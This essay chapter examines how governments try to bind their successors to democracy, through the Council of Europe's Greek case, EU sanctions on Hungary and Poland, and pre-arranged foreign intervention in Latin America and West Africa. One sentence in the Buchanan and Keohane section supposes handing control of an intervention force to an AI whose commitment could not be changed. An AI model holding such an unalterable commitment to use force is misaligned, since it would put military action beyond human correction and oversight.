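The politicians who drafted the European Convention in 1950 talked constantly about a future dictatorship in a member state. Greece became a dictatorship on 21 April 1967, when army officers seized power a few weeks before an election, arrested more than six thousand opponents and suspended parts of the constitution. Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015 were closer to the danger Teitgen had described, in which freedoms disappear one at a time. In both countries, a party that had won a free election used its parliamentary majority to take control of the courts. Each of these governments inherited promises that earlier governments had made to outside bodies, so their behaviour is a fairly direct test of whether lock-in works.

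### The Greek case

Greece had ratified the Convention in 1953 but had accepted neither the court's jurisdiction nor the right of individual petition. A prisoner tortured by police in Athens therefore could not complain to Strasbourg himself, and only another member state could do it for him. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) urged member states to bring a case, and later presented this as a chance for the Greek government to show that its measures were necessary.

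Denmark, Norway and Sweden filed identical complaints on 20 September 1967, and the Netherlands followed a week later. They had little to gain, and Greek boycott threats worried their exporters. The Netherlands soon stopped taking an active part. Britain declined to join and, like France and West Germany, cared more about keeping Greece in NATO. The case went ahead because Scandinavian public opinion strongly opposed the junta, opposition that no Greek politician could have counted on in 1953.

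The junta replied that a communist threat had created an emergency, in which the Convention lets governments suspend some rights. In March 1968 the Scandinavian governments expanded their complaint to include torture, which the Convention forbids even in an emergency. Investigators from the European Commission of Human Rights heard 88 witnesses. Two men whom the junta had sent abroad to testify for it escaped to the Norwegian delegation. The investigators visited Greece in March 1969 but broke off the trip because officials kept them out of the places that held political prisoners.

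The Commission adopted its report of more than 1,200 pages in November 1969. It had examined thirty cases of alleged torture and considered eleven proved beyond reasonable doubt, but Greek obstruction had kept it from fully investigating many others. It concluded that the government tortured people as a matter of policy, the first such finding by an international human rights body against any state. It also voted ten to five to reject the government's claim of an emergency.

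The Commission could not order the junta to do anything. The Committee of Ministers could, but it had to wait three months before voting on the Commission's report. The ministers were already due to meet on 12 December 1969, however, to consider removing Greece from the Council of Europe, and by then newspapers had printed extracts from a leaked copy of the report. Eleven of the eighteen member states sponsored the motion. The Greek foreign minister, Panagiotis Pipinelis, saw that he would lose the vote, announced that Greece was leaving the Council and walked out.

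### The exit clause

Greece was entitled to leave the Convention under rules that were then in Article 65 and are now in the Council of Europe's *Article 58*. A state can leave after five years as a party, with six months' notice, but remains responsible for anything it did before its departure took effect. A state that leaves the Council of Europe also leaves the Convention, on the same terms. The Greek colonels were the first to use this exit, which Attlee's government had wanted for later British governments.

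The notice period kept Greece bound by the Convention until 13 June 1970. In the Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1 of the Committee of Ministers* (1970), adopted on 15 April, the ministers found that Greece had violated nine articles of the Convention and the guarantee of free elections in its first protocol. They published the Commission's report and urged the junta to stop torturing prisoners and to release people it was holding by administrative order. They saw no point in taking the usual next step of setting a deadline for Greece to correct the violations. The junta had already called the report "null and void" and refused to take part in the discussion.

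On 10 April 1970 Denmark, Norway and Sweden complained about the military trial of 34 opponents of the Greek junta, one of whom seemed likely to be executed. The Commission accepted the complaint under the rule on earlier acts, because the trial had begun before Greece's withdrawal took effect. By October it had given up because it could not establish the facts without Greek cooperation. The military court did not have any of the 34 executed, but it is unclear whether the complaint influenced this.

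Duterte's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court left him personally liable to arrest when a rival came to power. The Convention makes the state liable, so it does not expose leaders to arrest. By the time Greece was willing to answer for the junta's violations, its ministers were people who had opposed them. In the Council of Europe's *The Greek Case* (1974), dated two days before Greece rejoined, the Committee of Ministers cited "fundamental changes" in Greece and ended its examination. Russia, the only other state to have left, did so in 2022 and has also refused to carry out judgments about its conduct while it was a member.

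People close to the Greek case disagreed about whether it had restrained the junta. James Becket, a lawyer who collected testimony for Amnesty International, was sure that outside scrutiny had reduced the number of people tortured. On the day the Commission adopted its report, the junta signed an agreement with the Red Cross to try to show that it meant to reform. Ill-treatment declined afterwards, although the agreement lapsed in 1971. Max Sørensen, a member of the Commission, thought the ministers had wasted an opportunity by threatening expulsion too early. He believed Greece might have given way to pressure because it depended on European trade and American military support. The historian Effie Pedaliu counters that the junta was never willing to change. The United States probably wouldn't have pressed Greece anyway, since it wanted to keep Greece in the Council and later blocked a proposal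 for NATO sanctions.

The junta collapsed in July 1974, when it could not respond to Turkey's invasion of Cyprus. Its isolation may have weakened it, but it had survived for more than four years after leaving the Council of Europe. Greece's new civilian government rejoined the Council and the Convention on 28 November 1974.

Greece accepted the court only in 1979. It waited until 1985, eleven years after the dictatorship ended, to accept individual petition, the right its citizens had lacked in 1967. If lock-in were the main motive, the government should have been eager to grant that right. Greece moved much faster on the European Community, applying in 1975 and joining in 1981. Greek leaders hoped that membership would protect democracy, but it also brought trade and money.

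### How Hungary and Poland changed their courts

Hungary joined the Council of Europe in 1990 and Poland in 1991, and both entered the European Union in May 2004. They wanted to secure democracy, but they also wanted subsidies and access to a large market, and the existing members would not admit them without democratic reforms. It is therefore hard to separate the aim of binding later governments from the desire for the benefits of membership.

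Hungary and Poland faced much stronger outside enforcement than the Greek colonels had. Since 1998 every member of the Council of Europe has had to accept the Strasbourg court and individual petition. The EU has a separate court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which can fine member states. The EU also pays large sums to its poorer members and can withhold the money.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution. *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion* (Meyerrose 2020) describes how Orbán then removed checks on the executive, weakened judicial independence, restricted media pluralism and changed the electoral system, always by legal means. A new law cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed roughly a tenth of them, including many court presidents.

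Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won the 2015 election without enough seats to change the constitution. It first gained control of the Constitutional Tribunal, which could have struck down its laws, and then relied on ordinary legislation. Its most lasting change was to the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. According to Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026), judges had chosen most of the council's members, but after 2017–18 politicians nominated most of them. Poland's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the council was no longer independent, and the Strasbourg court reached the same conclusion in 2021. By then the new council had been nominating judges for three years, and it continued to nominate them.

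### The measures the EU used

The European Commission is the EU's executive and is unconnected with the human rights body in the Greek case. It can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law, and the court can fine the state if it ignores the ruling. A regulation in force since 2021 also allows EU governments to suspend payments to a state when weak courts or corruption put the EU budget at risk. Separately, the Commission can hold back some funds until a state meets the conditions attached to them. Article 7 of the EU treaty is the political remedy and can end with a state losing its vote.

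| Measure | Dates | Sum | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on judges' retirement, Hungary | November 2012 | None | Changed the law, but many judges did not get their old posts back |
| Order and ruling on Supreme Court retirement, Poland | October 2018, June 2019 | None | Reinstated the judges |
| Daily fine over the disciplining of judges, Poland | October 2021 to June 2023 | €1 million a day, later €500,000 | Refused to pay, but closed one disciplinary body and set up another |
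| Fine over asylum rules, Hungary | From June 2024 | €200 million, plus €1 million a day | Orbán kept the rules |
| Suspension of funds, Hungary | December 2022 to October 2026 | €6.3 billion at first | Orbán made partial reforms; the EU lifted the suspension under his successor |
| Article 7 | Poland from December 2017, Hungary from September 2018 | None | Very little |

The measure that required the least effort, a court order, produced the best result. In 2018 a Polish law lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them. On 19 October the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law while the court considered the case. About a month later the Polish parliament voted to reverse the law, and the judges returned.

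Hungary had lost a very similar case in 2012, but that case shows how little a ruling can achieve once a government has filled the vacancies. The judges could return to the bench or take compensation, but those who had been court presidents usually found somebody else in their post, and many judges took the money. In October 2020, another ruling went against a Hungarian law aimed at the Central European University, which had already moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

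Fines worked less well than the 2018 order, even though the EU has an unusually good way of collecting them. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted more than half a billion euros from the EU funds it was due. The Polish government closed the disputed disciplinary chamber in July 2022 but replaced it with another chamber in the same court. The EU's Court of Justice halved the daily fine in April 2023 because Poland had partly complied. Hungary's asylum fine grew even larger, but Orbán, who gained votes by opposing immigration, let it accumulate.

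The EU withheld much larger sums. Besides the €6.3 billion suspended in December 2022, Hungary could not draw on its share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund or on most of its regional development money. In May 2023 its parliament passed a law giving more power to a council that judges elect, and in December the Commission responded by opening access to €10.2 billion. The next day Orbán, who had threatened to veto membership talks with Ukraine, left the room and the other EU leaders agreed to start them. The European Parliament thought the Commission had released the money too easily and sued it. The judicial reform was a real concession, but Orbán could also bargain with his vote, which the EU needed on other matters.

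Article 7 failed for a similar reason. Four-fifths of the member states can declare a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values, but taking away a state's vote requires all the other governments to agree first that the breach is serious and persistent. Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other. The Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017 and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018, but the other governments held hearings for years without voting even on whether there was a clear risk.

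PiS also found a way to resist European enforcement while Poland remained in the EU. In October 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal, by then full of PiS appointees, ruled that parts of the EU treaties were incompatible with the Polish constitution. A month later it ruled similarly on the European Convention's right to a fair trial, as the Strasbourg court had applied it to the tribunal. Polish officials could then disobey a European judgment and say that their own constitution required them to.

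### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk formed a government that December. The Commission quickly rewarded Poland, clearing it in February 2024 to receive up to €137 billion in EU funds and ending the Article 7 procedure in May. By then Tusk's government had presented a plan for restoring the courts and taken some steps that needed no legislation, but it had not yet changed the main laws.

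The Polish government still hasn't done so. European rulings gave it strong legal grounds for treating the judicial council and its nominees as illegitimate. But it needed legislation to replace the council and settle the position of the judges, which the president can veto. Andrzej Duda, a former PiS politician, was president until August 2025. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, won with the party's support.

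In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have let judges choose the council's members again. Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa* (2026) reported that he proposed his own bill and did not rule out a referendum, while the government planned to get round the veto. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gave a non-binding opinion on a presidential bill on access to the courts. Gruszczyńska (2026), in *Komisja Wenecka nie zostawiła suchej nitki na ustawie Nawrockiego*, quotes a member of parliament who called the opinion "crushing".

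The government's main bill dealt with about 3,000 judges nominated by the politicised council, and with the rulings they had issued. The lower house passed it on 22 October by 231 votes to 200, with six abstentions (Rzeczpospolita, *Sejm za ustawą praworządnościową*, 2026). Nawrocki vetoed it at the end of November, arguing that it would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's constitutional power to appoint them (Notes From Poland). Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes cast. With October's 437 votes, that would have been 263, or 32 more than the bill received.

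Polish judges are divided over the president's veto. Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń* (2026) quotes some who call it a catastrophe and expect fines of many millions, and others who think it saved the courts from paralysis. Tusk's government would have to fit any fines into its budget, although it was the president who stopped the bill. Because a treaty binds the state and not a particular government, an outside court can end up punishing politicians who want to comply for what their opponents have done.

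Hungary's change came later and has gone more smoothly so far. Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán's in April 2026. In September the Commission's president said that Hungary had strengthened the rule of law (Euronews, *Von der Leyen says Hungary 'strengthened rule of law'*, 2026). The suspension ended in October (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). By then, about €2 billion of the original €6.3 billion had been lost because its spending deadlines had passed. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a €10 billion payment from the recovery fund. Sources quoted by Euronews expected a "minimal" penalty for the missed condition (*Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

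The money came with tighter rules against fraud and more openness about public spending, according to The Brussels Times' *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (2026). Hungary will also join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates and prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. Orbán had always refused to join. A government that fears his return has a reason to give such cases to prosecutors he could not appoint or dismiss, so this may be a new instance of lock-in. Agreeing to join was also a good way to please the EU when billions of euros were at stake.

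Hungary's new government faces a weaker presidential veto than Poland's. A Hungarian president can return a bill to parliament once or refer it to the Constitutional Court, but cannot block it indefinitely. The court may be a bigger obstacle. Its fifteen judges serve twelve-year terms, and parliaments with Fidesz majorities had elected all of them by the time Orbán lost. The conditions for EU money mostly concern rules and procedures, which a new majority can change within months. Replacing Fidesz's appointees will take much longer if the government waits for their terms to end, and if it removes them early, it will be doing what the EU criticised Orbán for.

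### Whether membership slows or speeds democratic decline

Most earlier research found that international organisations support democracy, especially by helping countries leave dictatorship. Meyerrose accepts this but argues that the same organisations can make elected governments more likely to weaken democracy later. Ministers and heads of government represent their countries abroad, so they gain power at the expense of parliaments, which often receive decisions already made. Membership also settles many policy questions in advance. Parties in a new democracy then have less to argue about, so they develop poorly and offer voters little choice. A leader who can't win support with a distinctive economic policy has more reason to stay in power by weakening the checks on him, and the institutions that should stop him are weak.

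Meyerrose compares Hungary and Poland with Spain and Portugal, which joined the European Community in 1986, before the Maastricht Treaty of 1993 greatly widened its powers. Executive power grew after accession in Hungary and Poland, with no comparable change in Spain and Portugal. But four countries are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. Estonia joined the EU on the same day as Hungary and has remained a liberal democracy. Meyerrose suggests that ethnic divisions may give parties in some countries something else to compete over.

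In *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In*, a manuscript that became an Oxford University Press book in 2026, Meyerrose tested the argument on 81 states that were at least minimally democratic in 1996. For each year, she counted each state's memberships in three kinds of organisation: those whose members take binding decisions jointly, those whose own officials or judges can decide independently, and those that cover many areas of policy. The Council of Europe belongs to the first two groups, partly because of the Strasbourg court. She then measured how far the state's score on a 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy changed over the next five years.

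Among the 62 newer democracies, belonging to more organisations of any of the three kinds was associated with a later fall in the score. When Meyerrose added the 19 mature democracies, only joint decision-making had a clear effect within five years, although the other two had one after seven. She takes this as a sign that older parliaments and party systems offer temporary protection.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Meyerrose's coefficients range from −0.06 to −0.37. Hungary's score fell by about 0.43 between 2009 and 2022, and she concludes that each additional membership leads to a decline between 14 and 86 per cent as large. This is hard to believe if the coefficients are on the same scale as the index. At the top of her range, one extra membership would lower a country's score by more than the largest five-year fall in her data, which is 0.35. Even at the bottom, five extra memberships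 would lower it by 0.30, although the average change is close to zero. The figures would make sense if she had multiplied the index by 100 before the analysis, in which case each additional membership would account for less than 1 per cent of a decline like Hungary's.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. If, as the lock-in argument holds, governments join strong organisations because they fear that a successor will dismantle democracy, and some of those fears are justified, membership will correlate with later democratic decline even if it does no harm. Meyerrose considers the possibility that struggling democracies join for protection, and she controls for the change in each state's score over the previous five years. This accounts for trouble that had already begun, but not for trouble that politicians could see coming, as Teitgen and his colleagues thought they could.

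Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) reach a related conclusion for different reasons. They argue that integration gives aspiring autocrats resources and political cover, because other governments expect membership to foster democracy eventually and hesitate to punish what look like minor offences. Hungary fits this account well. The EU paid Orbán's governments billions of euros for twelve years before it suspended any money over the rule of law, and the main centre-right group in the European Parliament kept Fidesz as a member until 2021. But this criticism concerns late and timid enforcement, so it could equally support a stronger enforcer.

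In *The International Context of Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist David Samuels looks instead at how world politics after the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001 changed the domestic politics of the powers that once promoted democracy abroad. If he is right, the organisations may have mattered less than their most powerful members' interest in using them. The Greek case supports this, since Washington's attitude probably protected the junta more than any clause in the Convention did.

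### Leaving, staying and returning to office

The Greek colonels left the Council of Europe. Orbán and PiS could also have taken their countries out of the EU, normally after two years' notice, but they stayed, largely because they had more to lose. The Council of Europe gave Greece a forum and some respectability, and the colonels kept their place in NATO without it. Hungary and Poland would have lost EU subsidies, open markets and their citizens' right to work in other member states, and most voters in both countries wanted to remain. An organisation that supplies such benefits is harder to leave, and it can threaten to withhold them. But until it withholds them, the benefits also help the government it is supposed to restrain.

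European help came late for politicians who had hoped to bind their successors. The junta ruled for seven years before a military crisis removed it, and PiS and Orbán governed for eight and sixteen years before losing elections. Europe did more once opponents of these governments had taken office, through readmission for Greece, money for Hungary and Poland, and judgments that a new government could cite in its support. But Europe could not give Tusk's government the 32 extra votes it needed to override the president.

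## Consent in advance to outside military force

European institutions could push the Greek colonels out of the Council of Europe and withhold money from Orbán, but they could not put anybody back in office. A government that fears a coup could go further by agreeing in advance that foreign troops may enter the country if somebody overthrows its constitution, even if the new rulers object. This kind of precommitment is aimed at a successor who ignores judgments and controls the police. Few governments have put such consent in writing, but diplomats and scholars have been drafting versions since 1945, and West African states adopted rules in 1999 that come fairly close.

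### The Larreta Doctrine

In October 1945 Uruguay's foreign minister, Eduardo Rodríguez Larreta, argued in a note to the American ambassador that the rule against intervention should not protect governments that repeatedly violated basic rights. Neighbouring Argentina had a military government that seemed to be drifting towards fascism. In November he sent a longer version of the note, the Larreta Doctrine, to all the American republics.

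In *The Promise of Precommitment in Democracy and Human Rights*, Long and Friedman reconstruct the episode from archives in six countries and find three commitments in the proposal. Every state would promise to stay democratic and respect rights at home. All would agree in advance to collective action against a state that broke this promise. The strongest states, above all the United States, would promise to act only through the regional system.

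Rodríguez Larreta soon explained that he did not mean armed force, and in February 1946 he set out a procedure. At least three countries had to bring an accusation, and two-thirds of the states at a meeting had to approve any measure. The most severe measure was breaking off diplomatic relations. If that failed, the matter would go to the United Nations. The doctrine therefore did not authorise an invasion, though many critics expected it to lead to one.

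Thirteen states opposed the proposal and eight supported it, and the division fits the lock-in argument fairly well. Guatemala had emerged from a long dictatorship the year before, and its president, Juan José Arévalo, faced coup plots at home and hostile dictators nearby. His government welcomed the proposal, as did Cuba and Venezuela, which were also fragile democracies. Uruguay itself had lived under a president who seized dictatorial powers in 1933. The dictatorships in Nicaragua, Honduras and the Dominican Republic rejected the proposal, as did Colombia and Chile, whose civilian governments feared a coup less.

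Brazil fits this explanation poorly. It was just leaving the dictatorship of Getúlio Vargas, when a government should be keenest to bind its successors, yet it opposed the plan. Its diplomats thought the plan endangered weak states. Long and Friedman add that supporting it could have caused trouble with Vargas, who was still influential. If so, Brazil hesitated because of the same fear that should have led it to sign.

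The United States supported the doctrine at once, mainly because it wanted joint action against Argentina. Its support did not help the proposal, because Latin American governments had spent decades seeking an American promise not to intervene, which they obtained in the 1930s. Argentina's foreign minister warned that the United States, as the strongest member, would control any policy of intervention. Mexico published a 44-page memorandum against the plan, and its opposition made it easier for smaller governments with worse democratic records to oppose the plan too.

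The United States also continued to act alone. In February 1946 it published a dossier accusing Juan Perón and his colleagues of collaborating with Nazi Germany, and within a fortnight Perón won a largely free presidential election. Rodríguez Larreta's proposal was receiving little attention by the middle of the year. The 1948 charter of the Organization of American States prohibited intervention by any state "or group of states", which ruled out the collective action he had wanted. In 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow Arévalo's elected successor in Guatemala, whom an effective restraint on the United States might have protected.

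### Naming the guarantors in advance

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane later designed a version that does allow military force, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011). They wanted to protect weak democracies when the UN Security Council fails to act, often because one of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Under their scheme, an elected government signs a contract with a group of democratic states, its guarantors, which may then intervene on its territory in defined circumstances.

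Only a government that won power democratically and still holds it lawfully may sign a contract consenting in advance to outside military force. It signs as the agent of its people, who are the real party to the contract. Some lawyers hold that a state cannot consent to the use of force against itself. Buchanan and Keohane answer that the force would be directed at a regime that had taken power away from the people.

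The contract names the guarantors and sets out how to decide which of them will act. This could appeal to a government that expects somebody to intervene anyway, perhaps a neighbour interested in the country's mines, because it can at least choose who intervenes.

Violence triggers the contract when the government is too weak to stop it or has already lost power. The violence might be the mass killing of civilians or, if the contract covers it, a military coup. Gradual erosion of democracy by an elected government, such as Orbán's in Hungary, never triggers it, because outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a disputed law undermines democracy or carries out what voters wanted.

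A legitimate government may cancel the contract at any time, so it binds only successors who seize power by force. Because an elected opponent can end it, the contract avoids the objection that lock-in takes ordinary decisions away from future voters.

Buchanan and Keohane add several safeguards:

- The parties register the contract with the UN, and nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can void it by a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply.
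- Before acting, the guarantors must discuss the alternatives and answer questions from states that doubt the need for force.
- Afterwards, they must let an independent body into the country to examine what they did and whether their reasons were sound.
- The contract lapses if the protected government represses its opponents, discriminates systematically against an ethnic group or threatens its neighbours.

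The procedural vote may be weaker than it looks. Permanent members have sometimes used the veto on the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural, so one of them could try to rescue a client's contract the same way.

Governments ought to want such contracts. Buchanan and Keohane cite figures showing that Africa had 67 constitutional changes of leadership between 1960 and 2005, and that 21 to 31 per cent of them were followed by an attempted military coup within four years. But the political scientist Aidan Hehir suggested that only states unlikely to break down would sign. Long and Friedman reply that Uruguay, Guatemala and Cuba supported the Larreta Doctrine although all three faced serious threats. This only partly answers Hehir, because those governments were accepting diplomatic penalties and he was discussing foreign troops.

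The guarantors may also fail to intervene. By the time of a coup, their voters or alliances may have changed, and Buchanan and Keohane admit that a legal obligation does not automatically produce action. They hope that clear criteria would make inaction more embarrassing. Officers planning a coup will judge for themselves how likely intervention is, so a doubtful guarantee deters them less. Giving control of the force to an AI system whose commitment to intervene could not be changed would be one way to avoid this problem, but it would mean a much greater loss of sovereignty.

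### Clean elections as the condition for protection

The economist Paul Collier would tie protection to how a government won office. He observes that rulers of very poor countries have learned to steal elections. He estimates that an autocrat who has to face voters can roughly triple his remaining time in power through bribery, intimidation and fraud. Foreign governments cannot credibly threaten to invade over a stolen election. But such a ruler fears his own army, which is more likely to remove him than the voters are.

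Collier's *Prospect* essay "More coups please" proposes using leaders' fear of coups to encourage clean elections. If international observers judge an election free and fair, foreign powers show the army a "red card", promising to do their best to put down any coup. If the observers find fraud, the powers show a "green card", announcing that they will not protect the government from a coup, though they do not invade themselves. A president then has two reasons to hold a clean election, to gain foreign protection and to avoid encouraging a coup.

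Collier's main example is Senegal in 2000, where President Abdou Diouf conceded defeat before officials had announced all the votes. In his account, the army knew that France no longer protected friendly governments from coups, and quietly told Diouf that it would remove him if he stole the election. This account depends on a private warning, and Diouf had a simpler reason to concede, since his opponent had won about 58 per cent of the vote, a margin that would have been hard to hide.

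There is more evidence for the protective half of the scheme. France guaranteed the security of many of its former West African colonies from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s and kept a chain of military bases to make the promise believable. Collier reports that these countries were substantially safer than otherwise expected. He also cites East Timor, where Australia flew in 2,000 soldiers overnight in 2006 at the president's request. He suspects that an explicit promise beforehand would have deterred the plotters and made the deployment unnecessary.

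The anthropologist Mike McGovern, who had recommended intrusive outside controls in Liberia, thinks the scheme would mainly encourage officers to stage coups. In Mauritania, soldiers removed a dictator in 2005, organised fair elections and left power within nineteen months, and foreigners widely praised them. Little more than a year after the elections, some of those officers' colleagues seized power again. McGovern blames the praise for this second coup and for later ones in Guinea and Madagascar. One country's history is not enough to prove that, especially since countries that have had one coup tend to have more anyway.

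McGovern's harder question is whether foreign observers would have approved the American presidential election of 2000. He suspects that their own politics would have influenced the verdict. Under Collier's scheme, that verdict could decide whether a country's army attempts a coup. Dropping the green card would not fully solve the problem. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), Collier asks only for protection "conditional upon the election being properly conducted", but officers would notice when foreign powers withheld that protection.

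### Who can withdraw the consent

Advance consent has a legal weakness that no contract can entirely remove. Wippman explains in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent* that a state may lawfully invite foreign troops, but someone has to speak for the state. International law usually gives this right to whoever effectively controls the territory, however they came to power. Officers who carry out a successful coup may therefore claim to be the government and cancel their predecessors' invitation, which would end the consent just when it is needed.

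A government can ordinarily withdraw its consent to an outside force. Egypt had accepted UN peacekeepers on its territory, and in 1967 it told them to leave. The UN Secretary-General decided he had to withdraw them, and the Six-Day War began within weeks. Critics thought Egypt had bound itself to let the force finish its work. Wippman suggests a compromise in which a state can always revoke consent but must give reasonable notice.

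The lawyer Tom Farer imagined a case closer to lock-in, in which some Caribbean democracies sign a treaty with members of NATO. If anyone seizes power unconstitutionally in one of the Caribbean states, the others may send troops at the request of the ousted officials, or by a two-thirds vote if nobody can reach them. Farer considers this lawful because the state consented beforehand. The opposing argument is that the UN Charter's ban on force is so fundamental that only the government in control at the time of the intervention can waive it.

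Wippman thinks that usurpers acting alone should not be able to revoke a previous government's consent to outside force if they have not yet consolidated their control, or if other states still recognise the old government. This gives the guarantors a strong reason to act quickly, because the longer a junta runs the country, the stronger its claim to speak for the country becomes.

The historical cases support the same conclusion. In 1964 British troops put down an army mutiny in Tanganyika at the elected president's request, and hardly anyone at the UN objected. States tend to treat such brief operations as if the president had never lost power. Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, had been in exile for almost three years when the Security Council authorised force to restore him in 1994. The Council noted his consent but relied on its own power to act against threats to peace.

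Other states may also disagree about which government to recognise, and a rule that relies on their recognition then gives no clear answer. In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó, whom the United States recognised as president, asked the US military for help with "strategic planning". *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* records that China, Russia, Turkey and Cuba continued to back Nicolás Maduro.

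Cyprus is a discouraging example of consent by treaty. When the island became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution. If they failed to agree, each could act alone, but only to restore the order that the treaties had created. In July 1974 the Greek junta sponsored a coup against the president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty. According to Kareklas's *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, Turkey would not say whether it meant to restore Makarios or to leave once it controlled the island. The coup soon collapsed and Makarios returned that December, but Turkish troops stayed and still hold about a third of the island. The treaty clearly limited what the guarantors could do, but it did not stop Greece from organising the coup or Turkey from using it to occupy territory.

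### West Africa's rules and three crises

West African governments have gone furthest towards a standing arrangement, through the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which began as a trade bloc. In 1990 ECOWAS sent several thousand soldiers to Liberia, although no rule clearly allowed it. President Samuel Doe welcomed them, but rebels controlled most of the country, and Wippman argues that Doe could no longer consent on Liberia's behalf. ECOWAS itself cited humanitarian reasons rather than Doe's consent.

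A 1999 protocol of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) lists the overthrow, or attempted overthrow, of an elected government among the grounds for intervention, and lets a council of nine member states authorise troops by a two-thirds vote. A second protocol, in 2001, declared "zero tolerance" for power obtained or kept by unconstitutional means. The African Union's founding treaty allows intervention on narrower grounds: war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The African Union had never used this power when Long and Friedman wrote.

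The clearest success was in The Gambia. Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in a coup in 1994, lost the presidential election of December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded, then changed his mind a week later. Barrow fled to Senegal, took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy there on 19 January 2017 and asked ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN for help. The Security Council supported ECOWAS's efforts that day but did not expressly authorise force. Senegalese and other West African troops crossed the border that evening, then paused for a last round of talks. The head of the Gambian army had already said he would not fight. Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January, Barrow returned a few days later, and foreign soldiers stayed for years to protect the new government.

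Barrow had never controlled any Gambian territory as president, so the usual test of effective control favoured Jammeh. Other governments accepted Barrow's consent because he had won an election and they already recognised him, which is close to what Wippman proposed.

In Niger, ECOWAS threatened force under the same rules but did not use it. On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and the army command sided with the guard the next day. ECOWAS gave the officers a week to restore him or face measures that might include force. It also imposed sanctions, and Nigeria cut off its electricity supply to Niger. While detained, Bazoum appealed in an American newspaper for the United States and other countries to help restore constitutional order. The junta said that his foreign minister had also authorised French air strikes to free him.

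ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare and announced that it had chosen a date for the intervention, but never sent the force in. Nigeria would have had to supply most of the troops, and its Senate urged President Bola Tinubu to seek a political solution instead. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war on themselves. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the organisation in January 2025, after giving the year's notice that its treaty requires. Bazoum was still a prisoner two years after the coup.

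On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bénin : un an après, retour sur la tentative de coup d’État* (2026) describes confusion that morning in Cotonou, the largest city. But Talon's government was still working, and most of the army stayed loyal. The government asked Nigeria for air support and then for ground troops. Nigerian jets went into action the same day, ECOWAS ordered in soldiers from four countries, and France helped with surveillance and logistics. Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, obtained his Senate's approval two days later.

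The attempt failed within hours. A year later, the authorities had detained about 80 people, according to allAfrica's *Un an après la tentative de putsch au Bénin* (2026), but the alleged leader, Lieutenant-Colonel Pascal Tigri, was still at large. Talon left office in 2026 at the end of his second term. His successor, Romuald Wadagni, replaced the army's commanders in November, as New Vision's *Benin president reshuffles army top brass a year after foiled coup* (2026) reported.

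Outside troops faced little organised resistance in The Gambia and Benin, because the local army refused to fight or was already fighting on their side. In Niger they would have faced the whole army and perhaps two neighbouring countries. A guarantee that works only when the local army has not united behind the coup is still useful, since hesitant officers may decide the outcome. But it is least dependable against the successor a government fears most, one backed by the whole army. The rules have not deterred many plotters either. Soldiers also seized power in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso between 2020 and 2023, and officers in Guinea-Bissau took power less than two weeks before the attempt in Benin.

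### Protection for whoever is in office

Benin's government was a doubtful candidate for a pact to defend democracy. Talon's leading opponents had gone to prison or into exile. The electoral authorities had kept the main opposition party out of the coming presidential election, and a month before the coup attempt parliament had lengthened the presidential term from five to seven years. Talon did leave on time, and a junta might have been much worse. But ECOWAS considered only whether soldiers were overthrowing an elected president. Collier's observers might well have refused Talon a red card, and his government's repression could have voided a contract under Buchanan and Keohane's rules.

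ECOWAS has been far more lenient towards presidents who extend their own rule than towards soldiers who seize power. In Guinea, Alpha Condé changed the constitution in 2020 and won a third term while his security forces killed protesters. ECOWAS did not sanction him, but it sanctioned the officers who overthrew him the following year. In 2015 its leaders had considered limiting every president in the region to two terms, but they dropped the idea when Togo and The Gambia, then still under Jammeh, objected. The governments that decide when to intervene could themselves be overthrown in a coup. Hessoun (2026), in *Face à la contagion des coups d'État ouest-africains*, reports that Nigeria had broken up a military plot against Tinubu.

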